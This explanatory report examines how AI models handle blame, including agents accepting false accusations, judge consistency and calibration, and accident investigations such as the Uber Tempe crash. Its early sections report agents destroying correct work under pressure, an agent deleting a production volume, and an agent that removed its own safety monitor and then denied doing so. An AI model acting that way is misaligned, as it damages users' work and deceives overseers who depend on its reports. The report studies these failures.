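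The agent can't tell whether the accusation is true, because the facts that refute it are in an outside system. But it has good reason to think the work is sound, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence. A judge model read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had accepted the blame. The researchers measured damage separately by replaying later events to see which now failed.

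In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's security certificate setting for a mismatch. The setting is correct, and there is no replacement certificate. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that removing the setting would disable secure connections to the site, but removed it anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These are the results for eight of them:

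| Model | Accepted blame, at least partly | Damaged correct work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The two columns measure different failures, accepting the blame and damaging the work, and an agent's actions can contradict what it says. Qwen3.5 9B usually accepted the blame and then made the damaging change. Claude Opus 5 seldom accepted blame, but it still damaged the work in about a fifth of runs. In more than half of those runs, it had first cited the evidence that the work was correct.

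The source of the accusation also mattered. When the accusation was in the project's own background files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. Among the types of pressure, appeals to authority did the most damage. Agents didn't protect the work better for having just checked it, as they relied less on the evidence for work they had just finished than on the evidence for work they had taken over.

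Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and then Claude Opus 5. But Claude Fable 5 wrote the tasks and the agents ran in Anthropic's tool, so comparisons between companies need some caution. Changing the tool alone raised Grok 4.5's damage rate to as much as 43.1%. A larger limitation is that every accusation was false. A model that denied everything would score perfectly on resisting blame, so the results don't show whether any model can tell a fair accusation from an unfair one.

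Simple safeguards helped both models the researchers tried them on, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. A rule against undoing verified work without new, checkable evidence reduced the rate of accepting blame from 39% to 17%. Blocking irreversible commands when the transcript already resembled a false confession reduced the rate of damage from 42% to 11%. The damage is a separate problem for investigators, because an accused agent that still has access to the files may change the evidence. Removing that access before questioning the agent is safer.

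### What a confession or a denial is worth

A confession is strong evidence only if an agent is much more likely to confess when it is at fault than when it isn't. In terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{confession})}{P(\text{no fault} \mid \text{confession})} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})} \times \frac{P(\text{confession} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{confession} \mid \text{no fault})}$$

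GPT-5.6 Sol accepted blame in 41% of the runs where it had done nothing wrong. Even if it always confessed when guilty, it would be only about 2.4 times (1/0.41) as likely to confess when guilty as when innocent. An investigator who initially saw a 50% chance that the agent was at fault should therefore be no more than 71% sure after a confession. For Claude Sonnet 5, which accepted blame in 3.5% of such runs, the ceiling is 97%. The true values could be much lower, because Mao and colleagues didn't measure how often guilty agents confess, and a real accusation may be more or less forceful than theirs.

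Apologies are even weaker evidence. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when a user disputes a claim. Apologies rose from 22.5% to 42.4% of replies as the challenge grew stronger, but 58.7% of replies with an apology still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1% of those without one.

A convincing account of what went wrong doesn't show that the model understands its error either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged which text a teenager had written and later explained their mistakes. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, and often described it as a fault in its own reasoning. Yet when it judged the texts in separate sessions, it was the least accurate and the most confident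 of the six.

The confession Crane got from the PocketOS agent was right that the agent had deleted the volume, but Railway's account of the API request establishes that on its own. The confession appears to add an explanation in terms of broken rules, but the agent had those rules in its instructions, so it could have listed them afterwards whether or not they had affected its decision.

Denials can be just as unreliable. On 6 October 2026, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own safety monitor while copying code from another project at OpenAI, then denied it to the human programmer, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). An investigator who believed the agent would have wrongly ruled it out as the cause of the monitor's removal.

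The agent may have answered without checking what it had changed, so its false denial doesn't prove a cover-up. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and had not determined whether its agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. Investigators can check the code to see whether the monitor was removed, but they can't rely on the agent's explanation to determine why.

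## Whether models' attributions are consistent and calibrated

An auditor model with no stake in an incident can still be unreliable. If it blames Railway on Monday and PocketOS on Tuesday from the same file, neither verdict is much use. A judge is *consistent* if it gives the same attribution when someone repeats the question or changes only irrelevant details. Researchers test this in four ways:

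1. Ask the same question again, word for word.
2. Change the order of the parties or of the evidence.
3. Change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as someone's gender.
4. Give the case to a different model.

The usual measure is the *flip rate*, the share of verdicts that change. The first test provides a baseline for the next two, because a model that changes 8% of its verdicts when the same prompt is repeated will seem to react to any edit.

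### Repeating and rewording

A model can change its verdict when it judges the same material again, even at the setting meant to make its output most predictable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites a test in which four models judged the same material ten times and changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts, mostly in close cases.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger test of wording, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four others then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and they could also ask for more information. The table gives the flip rates.

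| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| A persuasive remark | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
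| No instructions or list of verdicts | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

(The first row counts every post on which three runs were not unanimous. That is a stricter standard than in the other rows, so DeepSeek looks less stable on repeats than after small edits.)

Trivial edits changed few verdicts. Changing the point of view affected many more, and the third-person versions flipped the most. Not all of those flips are mistakes, since a sensible judge might discount a first-person account as partisan. But moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt adds no evidence, and it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. GPT-4.1 was the most repeatable of the four models, so a model can be repeatable and still depend heavily on how the question is set up.

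When the models weren't instructed to judge, they mostly gave advice, and the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of the changed verdicts are probably classification errors, because another model had to convert the free-text replies into verdicts, and two people who did the same for a sample agreed on only 66.1% of the replies.

Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped about 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one side. This is a concern for AI incidents, where several parties usually share the fault. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall, and they agreed least on the cases in which they rechecked their conclusions most often.

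When the narrator tried to persuade the models with a remark like "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models blamed the narrator slightly more often.

### Reordering the parties and the evidence

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether the order of arguments affects models' decisions, using 15 real appeals in which the judges had disagreed. Twenty model set-ups read the facts and an argument for each side, then decided who should win. Swapping the order of the arguments reversed between 11% and 58% of the outcomes.

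Suttle and Lillis compare these figures with how often each model gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments, and conclude that the swap mattered far more than noise. The comparison makes the noise look too small. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is nearly double 1 − p when p is high. Averaged over different cases, the expected disagreement can't exceed that formula's value at the average p:

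| Set-up | Gave its usual answer | Most disagreement to expect from noise | Reversed by the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 97% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 93% | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 92% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 40% | 58% |

Order probably affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts. Noise alone could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversals, and GPT-5 nano's reversal rate is not far from the 50% that coin tosses would produce. These verdicts all concern who should win an appeal, so reversal rates could differ for judgments of blame.

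The order of evidence has a clearer effect. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one incriminating and one exonerating part. The human participants were judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople from an earlier experiment. Everyone rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, and some also gave a rating halfway through.

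| Judge | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Gap | Gap with a halfway rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Evidence counted for more when it came last. The newer model was less susceptible to this than people, but still showed the effect. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully cut its gap by about 0.3 points, and none of the three prompts tested removed it. An investigator who feeds a model evidence as it arrives and asks for a preliminary view along the way would recreate the condition in the last column. It would be safer to wait for the whole file and run it in both orders.

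### Changing a person's gender

The largest test of whether an irrelevant detail changes models' judgments is *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, October 2026). It used GPT-4o to rewrite 11,270 two-person conflicts from the same Reddit forum in all four combinations of the two people's genders. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault.

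Making the narrator a woman cut the narrator's odds of being blamed by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other party a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. The other party's gender therefore had a larger effect than the narrator's, even though the models were judging the narrator. In one story, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because of the cost. All four models excused the narrator when both partners were men, but three blamed him when his partner was a woman.

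These odds sound more dramatic than the overall change in verdicts because they describe the effect on a given post, and most posts are not close calls. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 50% chance of blaming the narrator to 90%, but it raises a 0.1% chance to only 0.9%. Across all the gender comparisons, 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts flipped. Many of those flips cancelled each other out, leaving a net shift in women's favour of 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

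Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because 64% to 73% of the flips favoured women. The repeat test does little to detect this skew. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with its own majority verdict 98% to 99% of the time, yet 73% of its flips favoured women.

Changing one romantic partner's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex, which might have affected the verdicts. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romantic partners. A female counterpart still raised the odds of blame in every model, though by a factor of about 2 to 4. The leniency towards female narrators remained significant in three models. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) reports bias in the same direction, and the gap tended to shrink as the misconduct became more severe.

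An investigator can easily remove the genders of operators and victims from an incident report, but it is harder to remove the fact that someone is a victim. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models rated a person's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when that person had suffered a minor harm. People also show this effect. A model may similarly judge a company's earlier conduct too favorably because the company has just lost its database.

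### Language and the severity of the outcome

An incident can involve companies in several countries, so the language of the file may vary. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separately varied the language of the story and the language in which the model reasons, which most tests change together. On 847 English-language dilemmas, switching the story between English and Chinese changed a model's rate of blame by 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 points for switching the language of reasoning.

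Individual verdicts changed more often than those averages suggest. Each model's highest flip rate was between 16% and 37%. Models tended to be more lenient when everything was in Chinese, but they ranked moral considerations in nearly the same order, so the language seems to have affected how harshly they judged more than which considerations they prioritized.

There is much less evidence about severity. The Knobe effect concerns whether a side effect is harmful or helpful, and *Harsher on Male?* varied how bad the conduct was, so neither isolates the effect of the size of the loss. The PocketOS incident could be written as two vignettes, one in which the data are gone and one in which Railway has recovered them. The earlier conduct of Crane, Railway and the agent is the same in both, so a model asked how careless each had been should give the same answer both times.

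Changing only the severity of the outcome is a fair way to test whether a model judges care or foresight consistently, but this test is contested for blame. Many people think a driver who kills someone deserves more blame than an equally careless driver who doesn't, and philosophers disagree about whether they are right.

### Agreement between models

Any two of the four models that judged the reworded Reddit posts agreed on 63% to 77% of verdicts. Switching models can therefore change the verdict more often than rewording the story does.

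Even when several models agree, they may be making the same mistake. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among model judges helped less than expected because the judges' errors were not independent. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, their vote is unanimous but still right only 70% of the time.

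Consistency still provides some information about accuracy. In a general test of model judges, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that verdicts matched the reference answer 60% to 69% of the time when they stayed the same when the order changed, and 47% to 51% when they didn't. The unstable verdicts were about as accurate as guesses, but roughly a third of the stable ones were also wrong. The first three tests can show that a judge is unreliable but not that it is accurate, because the constant accuser from Arslan's supply chain, which always blames the same step, would pass them perfectly.

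### Judging responsibility and acting on it

A model may also give steady judgments of responsibility that don't determine what it recommends. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, from August 2026, tested 12 models on cases in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient B has a history of harming his or her own health, for example by drinking heavily, and Patient A does not.

People and models gave Patient B nearly the same average rating for responsibility for the behaviour (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5). But in a related set of cases about who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, while models that reasoned before answering chose Patient A 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%. Most of the time, the models chose at random. They also rated a decision based on B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9).

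When a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random, B's responsibility was acknowledged in most of the reasoning records and then set aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. This position is coherent, and many doctors would share it, but readers cannot infer a model's recommendation from its responsibility ratings. Ratings and recommendations may match more closely in a dispute over lost data, which has no comparable tradition of treating everyone equally regardless of fault.

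Models attributed less "fault" to the patient for missing out than people did, so an investigator may get a different answer by asking who was "at fault" rather than who was "responsible". Models also assigned much less responsibility when the patient had no access to information about the risk, while people's ratings hardly changed. If that carries over to incidents, a model that accepts Crane's claim that nothing warned him about the token would hold him less responsible than most people would.

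### Measuring calibration

An investigator also needs to know how far to trust each answer. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N answers into B groups by stated confidence. It compares the accuracy of each group with its average confidence, and weights the gaps by the number of answers in each group, n_b:

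$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose an auditor model names the step at fault in 100 cases, gives 90% confidence each time, and is right in 64. All the cases fall into one confidence group, so the calibration error is |0.64 − 0.90| = 0.26. Chance does not plausibly explain this gap. If the model's true accuracy were 90%, the standard error over 100 independent cases would be 3 percentage points, and 64% is nearly nine standard errors below 90%.

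Adding another 100 cases in which the model is 60% confident and right in 58 lowers the average error to ½ × 0.26 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.14. But the model's most confident answers are as overconfident as before, and those are the ones an investigator is most likely to act on.

An error of zero is not enough either. If the first auditor said "64%" every time, its ECE would be 0, and the investigator would have no idea which 36 answers to doubt. A more useful auditor might be 100% confident in 50 cases, all of them right, and 28% confident in the other 50, of which 14 are right. It has the same accuracy and also an ECE of 0. The *Brier score* separates the two by averaging the squared distance between the confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

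$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The auditor that always gives 90% confidence scores 0.30, the one that always gives 64% scores 0.23, and the one whose confidence separates its good answers from its doubtful ones scores 0.10.

### The missing evidence on confidence

No published study appears to report how well calibrated models are when they attribute failures or blame. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) comes closest. It asks models the same questions as an experiment by the law professor Chris Jaeger, in which people judged whether someone in an accident had been negligent, then rated their confidence. But the study concerns what laypeople consider reasonable, so a model's confidence can't be scored against an independent right answer.

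Arslan's supply chains would suit a direct test of calibration, since the origin of every defect is known and the auditor would only have to add a numerical confidence to its answer. The result might not hold elsewhere, though. When the same auditor read agents' reports, it was more than twice as accurate on one chain as on the other, so if it had claimed the same average confidence on both, it could have been calibrated on at most one.

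Some researchers use repetition as a stand-in for stated confidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 of the posts 15 times and measured how widely its verdicts spread, using *normalised entropy*:

$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here K is the number of possible verdicts, which is five, and p_k is the share of answers giving verdict k. Fifteen identical answers score 0, and an even spread over all five verdicts scores 1. If 12 answers give one verdict and three give another, the score is 0.31. The score predicted which verdicts would flip when the wording changed. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at a score of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at a score of 0.4.

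Entropy measures only how consistent a model's verdicts are, so a model that repeated the same error 15 times would get a perfect score. The tone of an explanation is an even worse guide to whether a verdict is reliable. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the posts in the third person, the models' explanations became more assertive, even though this rewriting changed more verdicts than any other.

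### Three yardsticks

Saying that a model is right 64% of the time requires a standard for what counts as right. There are three possible standards, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

Agreement with human judgments shows how well a model predicts what people would say. This is the right measure for someone who wants to know how jurors or customers will react to an incident, but it can't show that the model's verdict is correct, because people also have the biases described above. For example, a model that matched the Polish participants perfectly would be more sensitive to the order of evidence than GPT-5.2 is. Agreement also depends on which people the model is compared with. In the comparison of English and Chinese, 12 of the 13 models were more lenient than the Reddit users, but people who volunteer to judge strangers on the internet may be unusually severe.

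When researchers plant a fault, they know where it began and can check a model's answer without relying on anyone's opinion. If they planted the defect at step 3, an auditor that names step 5 has failed to find its origin. This is the best test of whether a model can trace a fault, though planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. It doesn't show whether the model assigns blame correctly, because knowing that the fault began at step 3 doesn't settle whether the person at that step could have known better, or whether the company should have had someone checking at step 4.

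An expert finding can cover those questions because experts can interview people, examine equipment and consider duties that logs don't record. It is the only one of the three that resembles the result of a real investigation. But experts disagree. When Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge, they chose the same one in 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. The three engineers who labelled failed runs for In et al. often marked different steps.

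In and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 grade the models' explanations against the engineers'. The ranking of the models hardly changed when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on the choice of grader. But because models tend to share errors, this agreement is weak evidence that the grades are right.

It makes sense to test an auditor model on injected faults first, because a model that can't find a deliberately planted defect shouldn't be trusted on subtler ones. Comparing its answers with expert findings can then show how well it judges what those involved had a duty to do and what they knew. Preferably, several experts should work separately, so that their disagreement shows how much agreement to expect from a model. Comparison with human opinion should come last, and only if the aim is to predict that opinion.

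### Why shares of blame have no correct value

None of these measures can verify a statement such as "Railway was 40% to blame", because the same incident gives different percentages depending on what is counted. Three conditions were each necessary for PocketOS's lasting disruption: the exposed token, the agent's request and Railway's acceptance of it. Splitting the blame equally among them gives Railway a third. Counting the lack of the 48-hour undo window in Railway's API as a fourth condition raises its share to a half. Splitting the blame equally among the four companies instead (PocketOS, Railway, Anysphere and Anthropic) gives Railway a quarter.

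Weighting the conditions by carelessness, or by how cheaply each party could have prevented the loss, would produce more answers. The facts alone don't determine which rule to use, but a court or a contract can set one, and a share can then be correct under that rule.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, human mock jurors answered questions drawn from the path model of blame, then divided fault among the parties. Their answers predicted the order of blame fairly well but the amounts poorly. When the answers ranked one party above another, the higher party received at least as much fault in 84.0% of pairs. But parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other in only 37.3% of pairs.

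Readers can also mistake a percentage of blame for a level of confidence. "Railway, 70%" might mean that Railway deserves 70% of the blame, or that the model is 70% sure that Railway deserves the most. Only the second can be well or badly calibrated, and only if someone has specified what would make it true, such as most of a panel of engineers putting Railway first. An investigator can avoid the confusion by asking how confident the model is in a claim that evidence could settle, for example that the deletion would have gone through with a token limited to web domains.

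## Using models in accident investigation

Safety investigators look for the causes of an accident so that they can prevent the next one. Dividing up blame isn't their job, so they never have to decide whether Railway was 40% to blame. In aviation this is an international rule, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, adds that any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate from the investigation. A British order contains the same rule under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*.

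The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air, road and railway accidents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing sides and are not meant to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". The NTSB names one or more probable causes and recommends changes.

People suing for damages can't use those conclusions, because the U.S. Code keeps every part of a Board report out of civil damages suits over the accident. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (1998), however, the ban does not cover the investigators' own factual reports.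 The law therefore separates what investigators found from what the Board concluded, much as Arslan proposed for the reports of AI agents.

The no-blame rule also helps investigators get information, since people who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) says that good safety practice depends on a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents without fear of blame.

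### The crash in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash shows how much such an investigation can find. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo and was testing it at night in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The table follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), except for the 1.2-second figure, which comes from Smart Cities Dive.

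| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg, with the car travelling at about 45 mph |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The system kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency, but its design ruled out emergency braking |
| About 1 | The safety driver looked back at the road |
| 0.02 | The safety driver began to steer |
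| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Ryan and colleagues explain that each time the classification changed, the system lost its information about Herzberg's path, so it couldn't predict where she was going.

Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. A rough calculation suggests what the first decision cost. At 45 mph the car covered about 20 metres a second, so it was about 24 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. If the brakes had acted at once, slowing the car by 7 metres per second every second, its speed at impact would have been:

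$$v = \sqrt{20.1^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 24.1} \approx 8 \text{ m/s}$$

That is about 18 mph, less than half the actual speed.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her personal phone. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and too little protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's testing unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and that Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months before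 the crash.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged only the driver, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge the driver "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was only a matter of time. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on its civil liability either, which Ryan and colleagues call a missed opportunity.

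### What stopping at the driver would miss

An account of the crash that ends with the driver is incomplete, because her inattention and the software both pass the but-for test. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

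Ryan and colleagues list the main findings beside the party concerned and the legal outcome. They count every finding below as a causal contribution. The last column adds the NTSB's recommendations.

| Finding | Party | Legal outcome | NTSB's recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver not paying attention | Safety driver | Guilty plea | None |
| Little monitoring of drivers | Uber | Not tested in court | Finish setting up a safety management system |
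| Weak risk analysis, braking switched off, poor safety culture | Uber | Not tested in court | The same |
| Weak state and federal oversight | Regulators | None | Make companies submit safety plans, and have experts assess them |
| Crossing outside a crosswalk | Herzberg | None | None |

The NTSB made six recommendations to Uber, an association of state vehicle administrators, and agencies of two governments. It made none to the driver, although it had named her conduct as the probable cause.

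An investigator who blamed only the driver could recommend only a more careful driver. The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which suggests that this remedy wouldn't have worked for long. Anyone who sits alone for hours in a car that nearly always drives itself is prone to the same complacency. The moral crumple zone is therefore unsafe as well as unfair, because blaming the driver leaves the car and the company unchanged.

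Even the cause of the distraction is in dispute. The authorities say the driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's employee messaging program on a work phone. If they were right, her job was part of the distraction. No trial settled the question, and a model given only the NTSB's probable cause would have no reason to raise it.

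Ryan and colleagues' method is one way to account for the other parties. They draw a diagram of who had which task before the accident, then mark what went wrong with each task, using prompts such as "late", "missing", "insufficient" and "overloaded". They also label each party's link to the failure as causal, moral or legal. For Tempe, the diagram shows that the burden on the driver grew as other parties did their tasks badly, because a late warning from the system left her less time to react.

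Their moral labels are more debatable. They hold Uber's testing group morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its weak risk analysis, because staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising concerns. Those conditions may excuse an individual engineer, but they are a poor excuse for the organisation, which created at least some of the pressure.

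### Sorting causes into a standard scheme

To compare thousands of accidents, investigators have to describe them in the same terms. In aviation they often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four layers: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and organisational influences. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to read accident narratives from the NTSB's database and assign one or more HFACS codes to each accident.

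They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model wrote six answers to each narrative. An answer earned 2 points if its set of codes was exactly right. If it had only some of the correct codes, it earned 0.1 points plus 0.9 times the share it had found. It lost 0.25 points for each code that doesn't exist, and gained small amounts for correct formatting and good reasoning. The training then compared each answer's total, r_i, with the other five:

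$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training made answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Some rare codes had too few training examples, so GPT-5 wrote extra narratives for them. The test used 100 real accidents.

| Model | Exactly right | At least one code right | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 4% | 74% | 34% | 56% |
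| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 18% | 88% | 52% | 69% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 88% | 36% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 83% | 46% | 67% |

Precision is the share of the model's codes that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct codes that it found. (The recall figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini follow from their published precision and F1 scores, which combine the two.)

The first column of results uses a strict measure, in which a single surplus code makes the whole answer wrong. The measure in the second column is so lenient that a model would score 100% by listing every code for every accident. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that their small model outperforms much larger ones. It did on exact matches, but its lead over Gemini was six accidents.

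For an investigator who is going to check the list anyway, GPT-5 mini may be a better choice than the trained model because it found more of the correct codes (84% recall, against 69%). The investigator can quickly delete a wrong code but may never think of a missing one. The larger models also did better when every category counted equally, however rare it was (an F1 score of 0.37 for both, against 0.30). Current models would probably beat all of these scores.

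The study's main limitation, which a better score wouldn't fix, is that it covers only the first two layers of HFACS. Ahmadi and colleagues left out the rest because private flights rarely have an organisation behind them. Leaving them out is reasonable for light aircraft but would be a serious mistake for AI incidents. In the Tempe crash, the driver's inattention would count as an unsafe act and her complacency as a precondition, but Uber's decision to cut back to one driver per car and its poor safety culture belong mostly in the two missing layers. A model could therefore code the crash perfectly under this version of the scheme and still omit most of what the NTSB asked Uber to change.

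### Generating scenarios from safety reports

Models can also describe possible accidents that haven't happened. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential reports that pilots, controllers and other aviation staff voluntarily send to NASA. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as an emergency landing, and the model returns a list of contributing factors and a story that connects them.

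The researchers tested three small models in 12 set-ups. Between 4% and 98% of the outputs were invalid, meaning that they broke the required format, used values that weren't allowed or described the wrong outcome. Fine-tuning on past reports usually increased the share of invalid outputs. The best set-up overall gave Llama-3.1-8B three real reports as examples, and 13% of its outputs were invalid. Without the examples, only 4% were invalid, but the factors resembled those of real incidents much less closely.

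A second version takes the factors from a search algorithm and leaves the model to write only the story, which removes the invalid lists. The algorithm looks for combinations that have precedents in past reports. Its plausibility score for a scenario with p factors is:

$$\pi = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\delta_k}{\binom{p}{k}}$$

Here δ_k is the number of different combinations of k factors that have occurred at least once with the chosen outcome. Suppose the factors are icing and a communication breakdown. If each has preceded an emergency landing, but never in the same incident, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1. If both have also preceded an emergency landing in the same incident, even once, the score is 2/2 + 1/1 = 2.

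Scoring the parts of a scenario by whether they have happened before is useful for planning, but it would be a poor guide to the cause of a particular accident. A distracted driver has many precedents, while a system that discards a pedestrian's path whenever it relabels her had few or none in 2018. Such a score would have ranked the first explanation above the second, though both were true. New AI systems are likely to produce more failures without precedents.

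Mascia and colleagues present their tool as an aid to analysts, who must review every scenario. They measured realism by comparing the scenarios with real reports, so their results don't show whether analysts would find the scenarios sensible or useful.

### Asking about prevention and asking about blame

Oguz (2025) asked models to choose between a person and the organisation behind that person, which none of these aviation tests did. The study was a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models*. Oguz wrote 144 short reports in which a driver hits a tree and is killed or suffers a spinal cord injury. The driver is using a phone, speeding or exhausted, and is either on a private trip or delivering food. The driver's age and gender and the country's safety record also vary.

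GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each answered three questions about every report: how to prevent similar incidents and who should do it, who was most responsible, and how they rated responsibility at six levels, from government policy down to the people and equipment involved.

On prevention, about 90% of the models' 2,561 suggestions were for someone other than the driver, such as regulators, employers or carmakers. On responsibility, they named the driver in all 144 answers about private trips. For deliveries they usually named the company, depending on what the driver had done:

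| Delivery driver's behaviour | Answers naming the company |
| --- | --- |
| Exhausted | 48 of 48 |
| Speeding | 41 of 48 |
| Using a phone, judged by GPT-4o | 1 of 24 |
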